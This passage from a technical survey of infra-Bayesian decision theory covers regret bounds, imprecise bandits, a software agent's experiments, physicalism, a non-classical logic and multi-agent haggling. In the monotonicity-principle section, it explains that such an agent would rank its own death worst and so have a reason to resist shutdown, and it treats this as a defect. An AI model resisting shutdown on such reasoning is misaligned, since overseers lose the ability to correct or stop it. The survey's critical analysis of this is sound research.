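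Kosoy also qualified her position soon afterwards, saying that infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later extension of the theory, calls for a different fairness condition and that an agent built on it would one-box in the repeated transparent problem. She allowed that there might be a criterion weaker than pseudocausality that still excludes some of the problems updateless decision theory is meant to solve.

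## Regret bounds and the first implementation

Learnability means that a patient agent's regret eventually becomes negligible, but it doesn't limit how long this takes. A regret bound sets a limit, and proving such a bound usually involves writing down an algorithm that achieves it.

These bounds count rounds instead of discounting. Let $v_M$ be the highest expected reward per round that the agent can guarantee if hypothesis $M$ is true. The regret after $n$ rounds is

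$$\mathrm{Reg}_n(M)=\max_{\theta}\Big(n\,v_M-\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t\Big]\Big),$$

where $\theta$ ranges over all the ways Murphy can behave within $M$. The agent learns if this total grows more slowly than $n$. Constants aside, an agent whose regret grows like $\sqrt n$ loses an average of 0.01 per round after 10,000 rounds. At a rate of $n^{2/3}$ it needs a million rounds to do as well, and at $n^{3/4}$ it needs a hundred million.

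The policy that learns infra-bandits by playing the action with the best average has regret of about $n^{3/4}$ after $n$ rounds if it explores only in rounds numbered by perfect squares. It explores each action about $\sqrt n$ times, so its averages can be off by about $n^{-1/4}$, and an error of that size in every round adds up to $n^{3/4}$. It also has to try every action separately, which is impractical when there are millions.

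In general, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$, even on ordinary bandits. Telling apart two arms whose average rewards differ by $\Delta$ takes about $1/\Delta^2$ pulls. If $\Delta=1/\sqrt n$, the agent can't reliably find the better arm within $n$ rounds, and playing the wrong one half the time adds about $\tfrac12\sqrt n$ to its regret. If $\Delta$ stays fixed as $n$ grows, the agent can get its regret down to about $\log n/\Delta$.

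### Linear imprecise bandits

Kosoy's master's thesis reached the same two rates for a class of infra-bandits. Kosoy's *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits* (2024) announced the thesis, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published an abridged version in 2025 as *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*.

Suppose the arms are routes to work, and the outcome is whether it rains and whether the commuter is late. One hypothesis about a route might be that the commuter is late on 30% of rainy days, with no claim about how often it rains or what happens on dry days. This is a linear equation in the probabilities:

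$$P(\text{rain and late})=0.3\,P(\text{rain}).$$

In general, Kosoy describes a hypothesis by a list $z$ of unknown coefficients. The credal set of arm $a$ contains every distribution $\mu$ that satisfies $F(a,z,\mu)=0$, where $F$ is a known function, linear in $z$ and in $\mu$. Every arm has the same $z$, so data about one arm can help the agent learn about others. Ordinary linear bandits, in which the average reward is a linear function of the arm, are a special case.

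Credal sets of this form are affine, which means that if two distributions satisfy the equations, so does every distribution on the line through them, not only those between them. This rules out the range of extinction risks in the tiger example, because with just two outcomes the only affine credal sets are single distributions and the set of all distributions, which represents complete ignorance.

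The algorithm is a version of a classical method based on optimism:

1. Keep a list of the hypotheses that the data have not yet contradicted.
2. Find the one that guarantees the most, and play its best arm.
3. Keep playing that arm while the average outcome stays close to the credal set the hypothesis assigns to it.
4. When the average strays too far, remove the hypotheses that no longer fit and return to step 2.

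Murphy may choose a different distribution in every round, but the true credal set is convex, so if all of these distributions lie in it, their average does too. The agent is therefore very unlikely to discard the true hypothesis, and the hypothesis it acts on predicts at least as much worst-case reward as the true one. Murphy can keep a false hypothesis on the list only by giving the agent roughly the reward that hypothesis predicts, in which case the agent has little regret. If the rewards fall short, the agent detects this and discards the hypothesis.

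The resulting bound, up to constants and logarithms, is

$$d_Z^2\left(\frac1s+1\right)R\,\sqrt{d_W\,n},$$

where $d_Z$ is the number of unknown coefficients and $d_W$ the number of equations per arm. The number of arms does not appear. The other two parameters have no counterpart in the theory of ordinary linear bandits. $R$ is a generalised condition number, which roughly measures how much small errors in the equations can grow when one solves them. The sine $s$ measures the angle at which the credal sets meet the boundary of the space of distributions, where some probability is zero.

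A small case shows why the angle matters. Let there be three outcomes $x$, $y$ and $z$, with reward 1 for $y$ and 0 for the others, and compare two hypotheses about an arm:

$$P(z)=0.01\,\big(P(y)-0.5\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(z)=0.01\,P(y).$$

Since $P(z)$ cannot be negative, the left equation forces $P(y)$ to be at least 0.5, so the arm guarantees 0.5. The right equation allows $x$ to happen every time, so the arm guarantees nothing. The equations differ only by a constant of 0.005, and the agent needs a lot of data to estimate a coefficient that precisely. Kosoy found that both parameters are well behaved for hypotheses stated as conditional probabilities, like the one about rainy days, and suspects that one of the two is unnecessary for a certain kind of homogeneous infradistribution.

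The same approach gives regret of order $\log n$ when there is a suitably defined gap between the best option and the rest. Kosoy also proves lower bounds for some special cases. The paper's title omits the word "Bayesian" because the bounds hold for the worst hypothesis in the class and do not use a prior. Kosoy describes the work as a test on a toy model, which showed that learning with credal sets does not require impossible amounts of data. It is an open question whether linear models will have any role in a finished theory.

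### An earlier bound from game theory

A regret bound for infra-MDPs already existed in research on games. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) considers a player who faces an opponent over a series of episodes. Each episode has $H$ steps, and the next state depends on the current state and both players' actions. The player sees the states and its own rewards, but never the opponent's actions.

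In an infra-MDP, Murphy can take the opponent's place if each of his moves is a complete plan that names one distribution for each action the agent might take. Such plans can be extremely numerous, which would ruin most bounds for games. The bound of Tian and colleagues does not depend on how many moves the opponent has. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $n$ episodes, it is, for large $n$ and up to logarithms,

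$$H^2\,(SA)^{1/3}\,n^{2/3}.$$

A player that never sees its opponent's moves cannot learn the rules of the game, however long it plays. The algorithm therefore estimates only the value of each state, giving more weight to recent experience. It chooses actions by a method designed for adversarial bandits and runs efficiently.

Its regret compares the player with the game's minimax value, which is what the player could guarantee against the best possible opponent. This is equivalent to the infra-Bayesian definition. A more ambitious standard would compare the player with the best fixed policy in hindsight, given what the opponent actually did. Tian and colleagues prove that this standard is infeasible in general. In their example, the player must enter a secret code of $H$ bits to earn a reward at the end. The opponent scrambles the states afresh in each episode, so the player cannot tell along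 the way whether a bit was right. The player has to search through $2^H$ codes, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes until that number is comparable to $2^H$, which is about a billion for $H=30$.

This bears on the complaint that infra-Bayesian regret measures an agent only against what its hypothesis guarantees. That standard is weak, but the obvious stronger one can be unattainable in worlds with memory and an adversary. An algorithm may still do better than the guarantee, and Tian and colleagues show that theirs performs much better against a weak opponent than the bound suggests.

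### The decision-estimation coefficient

Both results depend on the special form of their hypotheses. For classical problems, *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) had introduced the decision-estimation coefficient, a number that measures how hard almost any class of hypotheses is to learn. A good decision should either earn close to the maximum reward or produce information that separates the hypotheses. The coefficient is the regret that remains after the best compromise between these aims. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* extends the idea to hypotheses that assign a credal set $M(a)$ to each decision $a$.

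At every round, the agent has a forecast $\hat M$ that gives a distribution over outcomes for each decision. Let $d^2(a,M)$ be the squared Hellinger distance from the forecast for $a$ to the nearest member of $M(a)$. (Hellinger distance is a standard measure of how easily data can tell two distributions apart.) The distance is zero if the forecast lies inside the credal set, so a hypothesis that allows everything is at distance zero from every forecast. If $\hat r(a)$ is the expected reward under the forecast, the coefficient is

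$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\hat M)=\min_{p}\,\max_{w}\ \sum_M w(M)\,\big(v_M-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}[\hat r(a)]\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_M w(M)\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}[d^2(a,M)]\le\varepsilon^2 .$$

The agent chooses $p$, a distribution over decisions. An opponent then chooses $w$, a set of nonnegative weights on the hypotheses that add up to at most 1. The condition makes the opponent favour hypotheses that the agent's decisions would hardly distinguish from its forecast. For a whole class, $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$ is the largest value over all forecasts.

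Suppose there are two arms, and the forecast is that each pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. For every $\Delta$, the class contains one hypothesis that arm 1 pays at least $\tfrac12+\Delta$ on average and another that arm 2 does, each leaving the other arm unconstrained. Under each hypothesis, the agent could earn at least $\Delta$ more than the forecast by playing the right arm. If the agent always plays arm 1, it never gets evidence against a hypothesis about arm 2, so the opponent can use one with $\Delta=\tfrac12$ and the remaining regret is $\tfrac12$. If the agent plays each arm half the time, the average squared distance between the forecast and a hypothesis is about $\Delta^2/4$. The opponent can then give full weight only to hypotheses with $\Delta\le2\varepsilon$. For a larger $\Delta$, it must lower the weight so much that it gains nothing, so the remaining regret is about $2\varepsilon$.

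The upper bound comes from an algorithm that makes a forecast in each round and then draws a decision from the minimising $p$. Its regret satisfies

$$\mathrm{Reg}_n\le 2n\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon+\alpha+2n\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/n}.$$

Here $\beta$ limits the total squared distance between the forecasts and any true hypothesis, $\alpha$ limits the total amount by which the forecasts overestimate the reward, and $\delta$ is the probability that these limits fail. If the coefficient is about $2\varepsilon$, as with the two arms, the main term is $4\sqrt{\beta n}$.

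The second limit is necessary because a forecast can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still be too high. In Appel and Kosoy's example, an arm always returns 0.8 and a true hypothesis guarantees at least 0.7. A forecaster that always predicts 0.9 never leaves the credal set but overestimates the reward by 0.1 every round.

Suitable forecasts come from a betting market like the one in Kosoy's 2017 paper, with a pessimistic bettor who profits if the forecast is too optimistic. Since no bettor can keep winning, both kinds of error stay small. For a finite class $\mathcal{H}$, the market achieves $\beta\le\ln(2|\mathcal{H}|/\delta)$, with $\alpha$ of order $\sqrt n$. At $\delta=0.0001$, going from a thousand hypotheses to a million raises the bound on $\beta$ only from 16.8 to 23.7. *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* (2025), the announcement of the paper, presents this as a link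 between infra-Bayesianism and the theory of logical inductors.

The lower bound is weaker than the upper bound. This table compares the two for three ways the coefficient might shrink, leaving out logarithms and the forecasting term.

| Coefficient shrinks like | Regret is at most about | Regret is at least about |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | $n^{1/2}$ | the theorem does not apply |
| $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | $n^{3/4}$ | $n^{1/2}$ |
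| $\varepsilon^{1/3}$ | $n^{5/6}$ | $n^{3/4}$ |

The two bounds are close enough to determine which classes an agent can learn at some power-law rate. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$, and forecasts with small enough errors exist, the regret is at most of order $n^q$ for some $q<1$. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power, no algorithm achieves such a bound. The same rate must hold for every hypothesis in the class. Learnability in the earlier sense doesn't require a common rate, so a class can be learnable even though some of its members take arbitrarily long to learn.

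The framework covers more than bandits, because a "decision" can be a complete policy for an episode, and an "outcome" can be everything that happens in that episode. Each episode starts fresh, so a trap can ruin only one. A hypothesis can assign any credal set to any policy, so in principle it can describe a predictor that has read the policy before the episode begins.

Appel and Kosoy work out two cases. For linear imprecise bandits, they reduce the factor $d_Z^2$ in Kosoy's bound to $d_Z$. An agent with twice as many unknown coefficients then needs about four times as many rounds to reach the same average regret, where the older bound implied sixteen times as many. For infra-MDPs in which the total reward per episode is suitably limited to 1, they prove a bound of

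$$H\sqrt{S^3A\,n}.$$

The rate is better than the $n^{2/3}$ of Tian and colleagues, but the dependence on the number of states is worse. With rewards on the same scale, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only when $n$ exceeds $S^7A$, which is 40 million episodes for ten states and four actions. The older algorithm is computationally efficient, but the new one is not. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient algorithm can reach $\sqrt n$. Such an algorithm exists for players who can see the opponent's moves, but the agent cannot see Murphy's choices in this way.

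These results concern how much experience an agent needs, not whether it could do the necessary computation. Kosoy later noted that even the linear bandits still lacked an efficient algorithm, probably because nobody had got around to finding one. Kosoy and Pathak's 2026 paper is about this computational question. Kosoy has also carried the idea of hypotheses with several permitted answers over to passive prediction, in *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025).

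### A working agent

In May 2026 Aryal and colleagues presented the first software agent to use infra-Bayesian beliefs and updates. It handles bandits and problems like Newcomb's, with finitely many outcomes and no states. At each step the agent computes the lower expectation of every policy on a fixed list, including randomised policies, follows the policy with the highest one, and then applies the infra-Bayesian update. It does not use the algorithms with proven $\sqrt n$ rates.

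As a check, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent a single a-measure containing an ordinary prior and ran it on four two-armed bandits alongside a Bayesian agent with the same prior. Given the same random seeds, the two agents behaved identically, as the theory requires.

In the interval bandit, each of two arms gives a reward of 1 with some probability and otherwise 0. An unknown mechanism, possibly hostile, resets the probabilities at every step, keeping arm 1 between 0.3 and 0.7 and arm 2 between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the arms' lowest possible probabilities and always plays arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. If arm 1 is at 0.7 and arm 2 at 0.4, the agent averages 0.3 less per step than it would with arm 1. Each Bayesian agent in the experiment is certain that each arm's probability is at a particular end of its range. An agent certain that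 arm 1 is better always plays it, and if the probabilities are actually 0.3 and 0.8, it averages 0.5 less per step than it would with arm 2.

The infra-Bayesian agent therefore does better in the worst case, but the Bayesian agents had unusual priors. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the permitted range would also choose arm 2, because the midpoints are 0.5 and 0.6. The test shows that the infra-Bayesian agent can act on the ranges without a prior, but not that it beats Bayesian agents in general.

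The agent also never learns here. If arm 1 yields 0.7 per step for a thousand steps and arm 2 yields 0.4, it stays with arm 2. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct, since a hostile mechanism could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its reward. But worst-case guarantees don't require staying with arm 2. The simple policy that learns infra-bandits would switch to arm 1 and still secure 0.4 per step in the long run.

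**Newcomb's problem.** In this version the transparent box holds \$1, and the opaque box holds \$10 if the predictor expects one-boxing. The agent one-boxes with probability $p$. A predictor of accuracy $\alpha$ reads this policy and predicts one-boxing with probability

$$q=p\,(2\alpha-1)+(1-\alpha).$$

The opaque box is worth $10q$ on average, and the agent gets the extra dollar with probability $1-p$. Its expected reward is therefore

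$$10q+(1-p)=p\,\big(10(2\alpha-1)-1\big)+11-10\alpha .$$

This increases with $p$ exactly when $2\alpha-1>0.1$, or $\alpha>0.55$. Above that accuracy the agent should always one-box, for an average of $10\alpha$ dollars, and below it the agent should always two-box, for an average of $11-10\alpha$ dollars. With a 90% accurate predictor, one-boxing averages \$9 and two-boxing averages \$2. At exactly 0.55, every policy averages \$5.50. The software agent chose the better policy at each accuracy tested.

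Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way predictions depend on the policy, so it had nothing to learn. Each policy then has an ordinary expected value, and the worst case doesn't affect the result. Any program that compared whole policies using this information would also one-box, as would an agent following evidential decision theory. The experiment confirms that the software can represent a policy-dependent problem, but it doesn't test whether the agent can learn one from experience, which is harder.

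In the trap bandit, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, the arm that gives rewards more often also has a small chance of losing 1,000 on each pull. The published figures fit runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of this catastrophe per pull. With those numbers, the agent loses an expected 9.6 per pull by choosing the dangerous arm over the other, and 0.4 per pull by choosing the worse arm in a safe world.

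Both Bayesian agents have a prior probability that the world is risky. The greedy one picks the arm with the highest expected reward. The other uses Thompson sampling, which means it draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if that hypothesis were true. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm pays more but no prior over whether the world is risky, and it evaluates each arm by whichever kind of world is worse for that arm.

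| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior probability of risk | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | none | 4.0% | 9.60 | 144.00 |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 4.0% | 9.60 | 144.00 |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 65.0% | 609.60 | 960.00 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 7.5% | 28.80 | 124.80 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 64.5% | 595.20 | 950.40 |
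| 1% | infra-Bayesian | none | 0.0% | 39.60 | 40.00 |
| 1% | greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.40 | 4.80 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 1.5% | 1.60 | 6.82 |

In the mostly risky worlds, a median regret of 9.60 corresponds to a single pull of the dangerous arm, while the badly misinformed greedy agent typically pulls it more than 60 times. A greedy agent with the correct prior does exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one, and the prior has to be very wrong before the greedy agent does badly. If an agent knows which arm pays more, each pull of that arm gains 0.4 in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one, so the agent should avoid it once it puts the risk above 4%. The misinformed agent put the risk at 1% when it was 99%.

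In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gives it a median regret of 39.60, equivalent to playing the worse arm in 99 of 100 pulls. Avoiding rare disasters does not justify this loss. An agent that always pulled the higher-reward arm would lose at most 960 in a risky world. With 1% of worlds risky, that averages at most 9.6 per run, compared with about 39 for the infra-Bayesian agent. The infra-Bayesian agent also cannot discover that its world is safe, because it avoids the only arm whose results could show this.

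The agent is too cautious because Aryal and colleagues merged the safe and risky possibilities into one hypothesis with no weights inside it. The agent that makes farewell calls every day because a meteor might come has the same problem. Kosoy's remedy for such pessimism would put separate weights on "safe" and "risky", but that would turn the agent in this experiment into the Bayesian one, and the weights would again have to be roughly right.

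Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's regret relative to the best arm grows in proportion to the number of steps. In the interval bandit, this is partly due to the choice of benchmark, since the agent has no regret relative to the guaranteed 0.4. They list problems involving several steps, continuous states and large classes of hypotheses as future work.

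## Extensions to physicalism, logic and several agents

The agents so far have a fixed interface with the world, through which they send actions and receive observations. Kosoy and Appel (2021) call such agents "Cartesian" in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. A real agent, however, is a physical object that the rest of the world can damage, copy or destroy. Kosoy and Appel ask how an agent could hold beliefs about a physical world without giving itself a special place in it.

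A Cartesian hypothesis has to predict the agent's observations. The laws of physics alone don't do this, because they describe particles and fields, not the pixels of one particular camera. The hypothesis also needs a "bridge rule" that locates the agent and translates between the two descriptions. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy gives Filan the example of someone throwing a towel over the camera, which turns every pixel black. "The constants of physics change when all my pixels are black" is a short addition to a Cartesian hypothesis, so a simplicity prior gives it a fair amount of weight. A physicist would find this law absurdly contrived, since nothing in physics singles out that camera.

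Bridge rules also make hypotheses longer. Solomonoff's method of prediction can learn a few thousand extra bits with few mistakes, but Kosoy and Appel argue that the added length still matters because learning to act can be much slower than learning to predict, as when an agent has to find a secret code by trial and error.

A physicalist agent instead starts with a description of the world from the outside. It knows its own source code, looks for where the world runs that code, and expects to see the inputs the code receives there.

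### The bridge transform

Let $\Gamma$ be a set of computational universes. Each one assigns an output to every program on a finite list. The list includes the agent's own program run on each possible history. Only one assignment is correct, but an agent with limited computing power doesn't know which. Let $\Phi$ be a set of physical states. Different hypotheses can use different sets $\Phi$. A physicalist hypothesis $\Theta$ is a belief about pairs $(y,x)$, with $y$ in $\Gamma$ and $x$ in $\Phi$. It is a convex set of contributions, the distributions with missing probability that Gelb uses for Newcomb's problem.

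The hypothesis links outputs to physical states, but it contains no list of the programs that the world runs. The bridge transform works this out by adding a third variable $\alpha$, the set of computational universes that the physical facts leave open. If all members of $\alpha$ agree on a program's output, the physical world contains the answer and the program counts as running. A contribution over triples $(y,\alpha,x)$ belongs to the transformed belief $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ if it meets two conditions:

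1. It gives weight only to triples in which $y$ is a member of $\alpha$.
2. Take any function $s$ from $\Gamma$ to $\Gamma$, replace each $y$ by $s(y)$, discard the weight wherever $s(y)$ is outside $\alpha$, and then forget $\alpha$. The result must belong to $\Theta$.

The second condition tests for independence. If the physical state doesn't depend on an output, the hypothesis must also allow the same state with a different output.

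Suppose there is one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and the physical world is a lamp. The agent assigns no probabilities to the output.

| Hypothesis about the lamp | Does the world run the program? |
|---|---|
| lit exactly when the output is 1 | yes |
| always dark | perhaps |
| lit with probability 0.9 if the output is 1, and 0.2 if it is 0 | yes, with probability at least 0.7 |

Under the first hypothesis, suppose the output is 0, the lamp is dark, and $\alpha$ contains both outputs. Changing the output to 1 would give "output 1, dark lamp", which the hypothesis excludes, so $\alpha$ can contain only 0. Under the second hypothesis, the changed pair is allowed, so $\alpha$ may contain both outputs. Under the third, the two distributions for the lamp overlap by 0.2 on "lit" and 0.1 on "dark". Kosoy and Appel prove that the total overlap, 0.3, is the highest probability that the program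 isn't running.

The construction needs uncertainty without probabilities. If the output is certainly 0 and the lamp is always dark under a hypothesis, then changing the output gives a pair that the hypothesis excludes, so the program counts as running although nothing physical depends on it. Kosoy says ordinary Bayesian hypotheses all fail in roughly this way. For example, if you already know what 2 + 2 is, you will always conclude that the universe is computing it.

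### What the theorems establish

Most of the theorems in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* show that the transform behaves sensibly on finite sets. Forgetting $\alpha$ gives back the original hypothesis. Using $\alpha$ as the physical state and applying the transform again adds no information about computations. Making the hypothesis more precise, or describing the physical state in more detail, never makes the conclusion about which computations are running less precise.

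The agent transforms each hypothesis in its prior before mixing them, because mixing first can lose the implication that a program is running. Suppose one hypothesis is that the lamp shows the program's output, and another is that it shows the opposite. Each implies that the program is running. In an even mixture of the two, the lamp is lit half the time whatever the output is, so it carries no information about the output, and the mixture does not imply that the program is running. Kosoy and Appel prove that the two orders are equivalent if the physical state records which hypothesis is true.

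The agent's utility is a function of $y$ and $\alpha$, so it depends on which computations run and what they output. A selfish agent cares about its own program, run on the histories it experiences. An agent that wants diamonds cares about computations that simulate a physics in which "diamond" has a definition. Since $\Gamma$ stays the same when $\Phi$ changes, the agent doesn't have to redefine its goals when it finds a better physical theory.

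A hypothesis under which the agent never exists gives every policy the same value, so it has no effect on behaviour, just like the hypothesis of certain doom. Theories that explain why the agent exists, such as evolution, therefore have more influence on its choices. A Cartesian agent takes its own existence as given, so it needs no theory to explain it.

The main link with the basic theory is a translation theorem. Any causal law can be rewritten as a physicalist hypothesis by taking complete histories as the physical states and assuming nothing about what the agent's program outputs. Kosoy and Appel prove that, for a selfish agent, each policy then has the same value as it had under the law. This still holds if the agent has a computer, as long as the programs it can run aren't entangled with its own choices. The result fails for pseudocausal laws. In counterfactual mugging, Omega may run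 the agent's program to find out whether it would pay, and a selfish physicalist agent counts that run as one of its own experiences.

Physicalism uses the basic theory's objects but, apart from this translation, doesn't rest on its theorems. Learnability and the regret bounds don't carry over. Traps make it impossible in general to learn which physical hypothesis is true, so Kosoy has sketched a definition of learning in which a physicalist agent learns facts about computable mathematics instead. Even a follow-up paper, *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, calls the framework "still somewhat tentative".

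### The monotonicity principle

If the lamp is always dark, the world may or may not be running the program. No hypothesis can rule out that a program is running, because a closer look at the world might always reveal some small-scale process that depends on it. Kosoy and Appel prove in general that if the transformed belief allows some triple, it also allows the same triple with a smaller $\alpha$ that still contains $y$. A smaller $\alpha$ means that more computations are running.

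Murphy can therefore add any computations he likes. Treat each computation as simply running or not running, and let $u(R)$ be the agent's utility when the set $R$ is running. The agent then behaves as if its utility were

$$u'(R)=\min_{R'\supseteq R}u(R').$$

Adding computations to $R$ leaves Murphy fewer sets to choose from, so it cannot lower $u'$. This is the monotonicity principle, and it means that an agent of this kind can never prefer that some computation not happen.

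Kosoy illustrates the principle with an agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Suppose it dislikes the red room.

| What the world runs | Utility $u$ | Utility the agent acts on, $u'$ |
|---|---|---|
| neither room | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| red room only | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| green room only | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| both rooms | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the right-hand column, an agent never gains by avoiding the red room. Whatever the initial utilities, "neither" ranks lowest and "both" highest. A selfish agent must therefore rank death as the worst outcome, which gives it a reason to resist being shut down, and it can never lose by being copied. For an agent that cares about the whole world, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything.

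Matolcsi criticizes this in *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*. Suppose the quarks around us might be running all sorts of computations, including people being tortured and people eating ice cream. An ordinary agent has no reason to expect more of one than the other, so it still prefers to prevent a torture. An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst case, in which the quarks are running many torture computations and no ice cream ones. If a second copy of an experience adds nothing to the first, then preventing a torture achieves nothing, while serving ice cream still does some good. Matolcsi notes that counting every copy in full would remove the problem but require reworking physicalism, which relies heavily on the assumption that extra copies add little.

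Kosoy and Appel had already called the principle odd, since people can imagine worlds worse than nothing. They offered four responses, in order of plausibility:

- A perfect physicalist must obey the principle, but humans aren't perfect physicalists.
- Something is wrong with the formalism.
- No agent can be certain that death is the end, so a preference for death over a terrible life may reflect a belief about what comes after it.
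- The principle is correct, and we should accept its consequences.

They also argued that the practical damage might be small. An AI that adopted a person's goals in monotone form would choose wrongly between the end of everything and something worse, but a great deal must already have gone wrong for it to face that choice. It could also go wrong by creating separate worlds, some good and some terrible, but it would usually have no incentive to do so. An exception is an AI that serves several people and builds each of them a world, because one person's world might contain atrocities against another person.

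I don't think any of these replies answers Matolcsi satisfactorily, and "usually no incentive" is a weak safeguard when the agent places no value on preventing suffering. In a later review of the article, Kosoy called monotonicity the strongest objection to it and said that every solution she knew required accepting some strange philosophical conclusion.

### A version without monotonicity, and what it costs

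*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) presents a second bridge transform, whose mathematics Ogren credits to Kosoy. The original "liberal" transform keeps every contribution that passes the two conditions. The new "conservative" one starts with only those that leave $\alpha$ as large as possible, and so add no computations beyond what the hypothesis requires. It then closes this set under the same changes of output as before and adds mixtures and limits. For the lamp that is always dark, the conservative transform implies that the world doesn't run the program. Murphy can no longer add computations freely, so an agent can prefer an empty world to one with a red room.

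Ogren proves that the result is always a consistent belief about what is running, and that the conservative transform can produce every such belief. The liberal transform produces only the monotone ones. The new version also lets a selfish agent with several copies care about all of them, whereas the utility proposed in the original article depended only on the best-off copy.

The drawback is that a more precise hypothesis can now lead to a conclusion that the vaguer one excluded. In Ogren's counterexample, a program outputs 1 or 2 and there is only one possible physical state. The conservative transform implies that the world isn't running the program if the agent knows nothing about the output, but that it is running the program if the agent's hypothesis is that the output is 1. Narrowing a credal set can never lower an agent's guaranteed utility. Here, though, if an agent gets utility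 0 when the program runs and 1 otherwise, learning the arithmetical fact that the output is 1 would lower its guaranteed utility from 1 to 0, although nothing physical had changed.

Kosoy and Appel had considered this option in 2021 but set it aside because they expected the loss to damage the agent's ability to learn. Ogren regards monotonicity as resolved and considers the missing learning theory the biggest remaining gap. But the two questions are connected, and it is too early to tell whether the loss is acceptable until someone proves that a non-monotonic agent can learn.

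### Transparent Newcomb for a physicalist agent

A physicalist agent also needs a rule for what would happen if it followed a different policy. Updateless decision theory would assume that the agent's program outputs what the policy prescribes on every history. Kosoy and Appel reject this because it makes the agent responsible for copies of itself with false memories, and an agent that can't trust its memory can't learn. Their rule, which they call tentative, requires the program to match the policy only on histories whose remembered actions the program really outputs and the world really runs.

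A physicalist agent one-boxes in the repeated transparent version of Newcomb's problem, as Ogren pointed out in correcting Kosoy. The rule suggests that this is because seeing a full box involves no false memory of the agent's own actions, so the program must match the policy in that case even if the box is never full. Murphy therefore can't have Omega predict that a one-boxing agent would two-box.

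The agent still departs from updateless decision theory in other cases. In one of Kosoy's examples, it presses button A or button B and then faces Newcomb's problem. Omega fills the opaque box only if the agent would one-box both after pressing A and after pressing B. An updateless agent one-boxes. Suppose the physicalist agent's policy is to press A. A history in which it pressed B then contains an action that its program doesn't output, so the rule doesn't constrain what the program does next. Kosoy describes the version that pressed B as "not really me" from the agent's point of view. Murphy can suppose that the program would two-box after B, which leaves the opaque box empty whatever the agent does after A, so the agent may as well take both boxes.

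### A logic whose statements are beliefs

A simplicity prior requires a language for writing hypotheses down, so that shorter ones can get more weight. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* (2023) sets out to build such a language from logical connectives that act on beliefs. On finite sets, each connective corresponds to a simple operation:

| Connective | Operation on beliefs |
|---|---|
| $A$ and $B$ | the intersection of the two sets |
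| $A$ or $B$ | the closed convex hull of their union |
| for some $y$ | the pushforward that forgets $y$ |

For Ellsberg's urn, the beliefs "red has probability 1/3" and "black is at least as likely as yellow" combine into the belief that black has a probability between 1/3 and 2/3.

The logic isn't classical, because "and" doesn't distribute over "or". "Certainly heads or certainly tails" becomes the set of all distributions over the two sides, because the convex hull includes every mixture of the two. Its conjunction with "the coin is fair" is therefore just "the coin is fair". Distributing first instead gives "fair and certainly heads" or "fair and certainly tails". Both are contradictions, so their disjunction is too.

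A higher-order logic also has statements about statements, which here means beliefs about beliefs. The space of beliefs about a single coin is already infinite, and the constructions of the basic theory only work if the connectives are continuous on such spaces. Intersection of credal sets isn't continuous. For example, "the probability of heads is 0.5" contradicts "the probability of heads is $0.5+\tfrac1n$" for every $n$, but the two statements become identical as $n\to\infty$.

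Contributions make conjunction continuous on finite sets. With $n=100$, the two statements share a contribution of 0.5 on heads and 0.49 on tails, so only 0.01 of the probability is lost to contradiction, and this loss shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Kosoy has listed continuous conjunction among the advantages of these fuzzy beliefs over crisp ones. On infinite spaces, conjunction can still be discontinuous. For example, certainty that a number is $\tfrac1n$ shares no weight with certainty that it is 0 for any $n$, even though the first belief converges to the second. A higher-order semantics needs a class of spaces that includes its own spaces of beliefs and keeps every connective continuous, and the 2023 work left open the problem of finding one. The logic uses the basic theory's sets and operations but none of the theorems about regret.

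### Haggling between learners

Two learners of similar complexity can't each have a complete model of the other, which was one of the original reasons for incomplete hypotheses. Hanna Gabor's *Infra-Bayesian haggling* (2024) develops an idea of Kosoy's about what happens when such learners play the same game repeatedly. Each player is optimistic in the same way as Kosoy's algorithm for linear imprecise bandits. It acts on the most promising hypothesis that fits everything seen so far, and switches when an observation contradicts that hypothesis. If several hypotheses are equally promising, the player draws one according to the prior.

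The players know their own rewards and see one another's actions. They may have different priors and hypotheses, but each player has finitely many hypotheses. A hypothesis has finitely many states and, for each state and action, a list of what the others might do, with no probabilities. The player must always be able to return to the starting state, which excludes traps such as an opponent who never forgives a defection. Every player has one hypothesis that allows the others to do anything, so the player's observations can never rule out all of the hypotheses.

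Gabor proves a guarantee for each player separately. If hypothesis $h$ is true and guarantees the value $V_h$, the player's utility is at least

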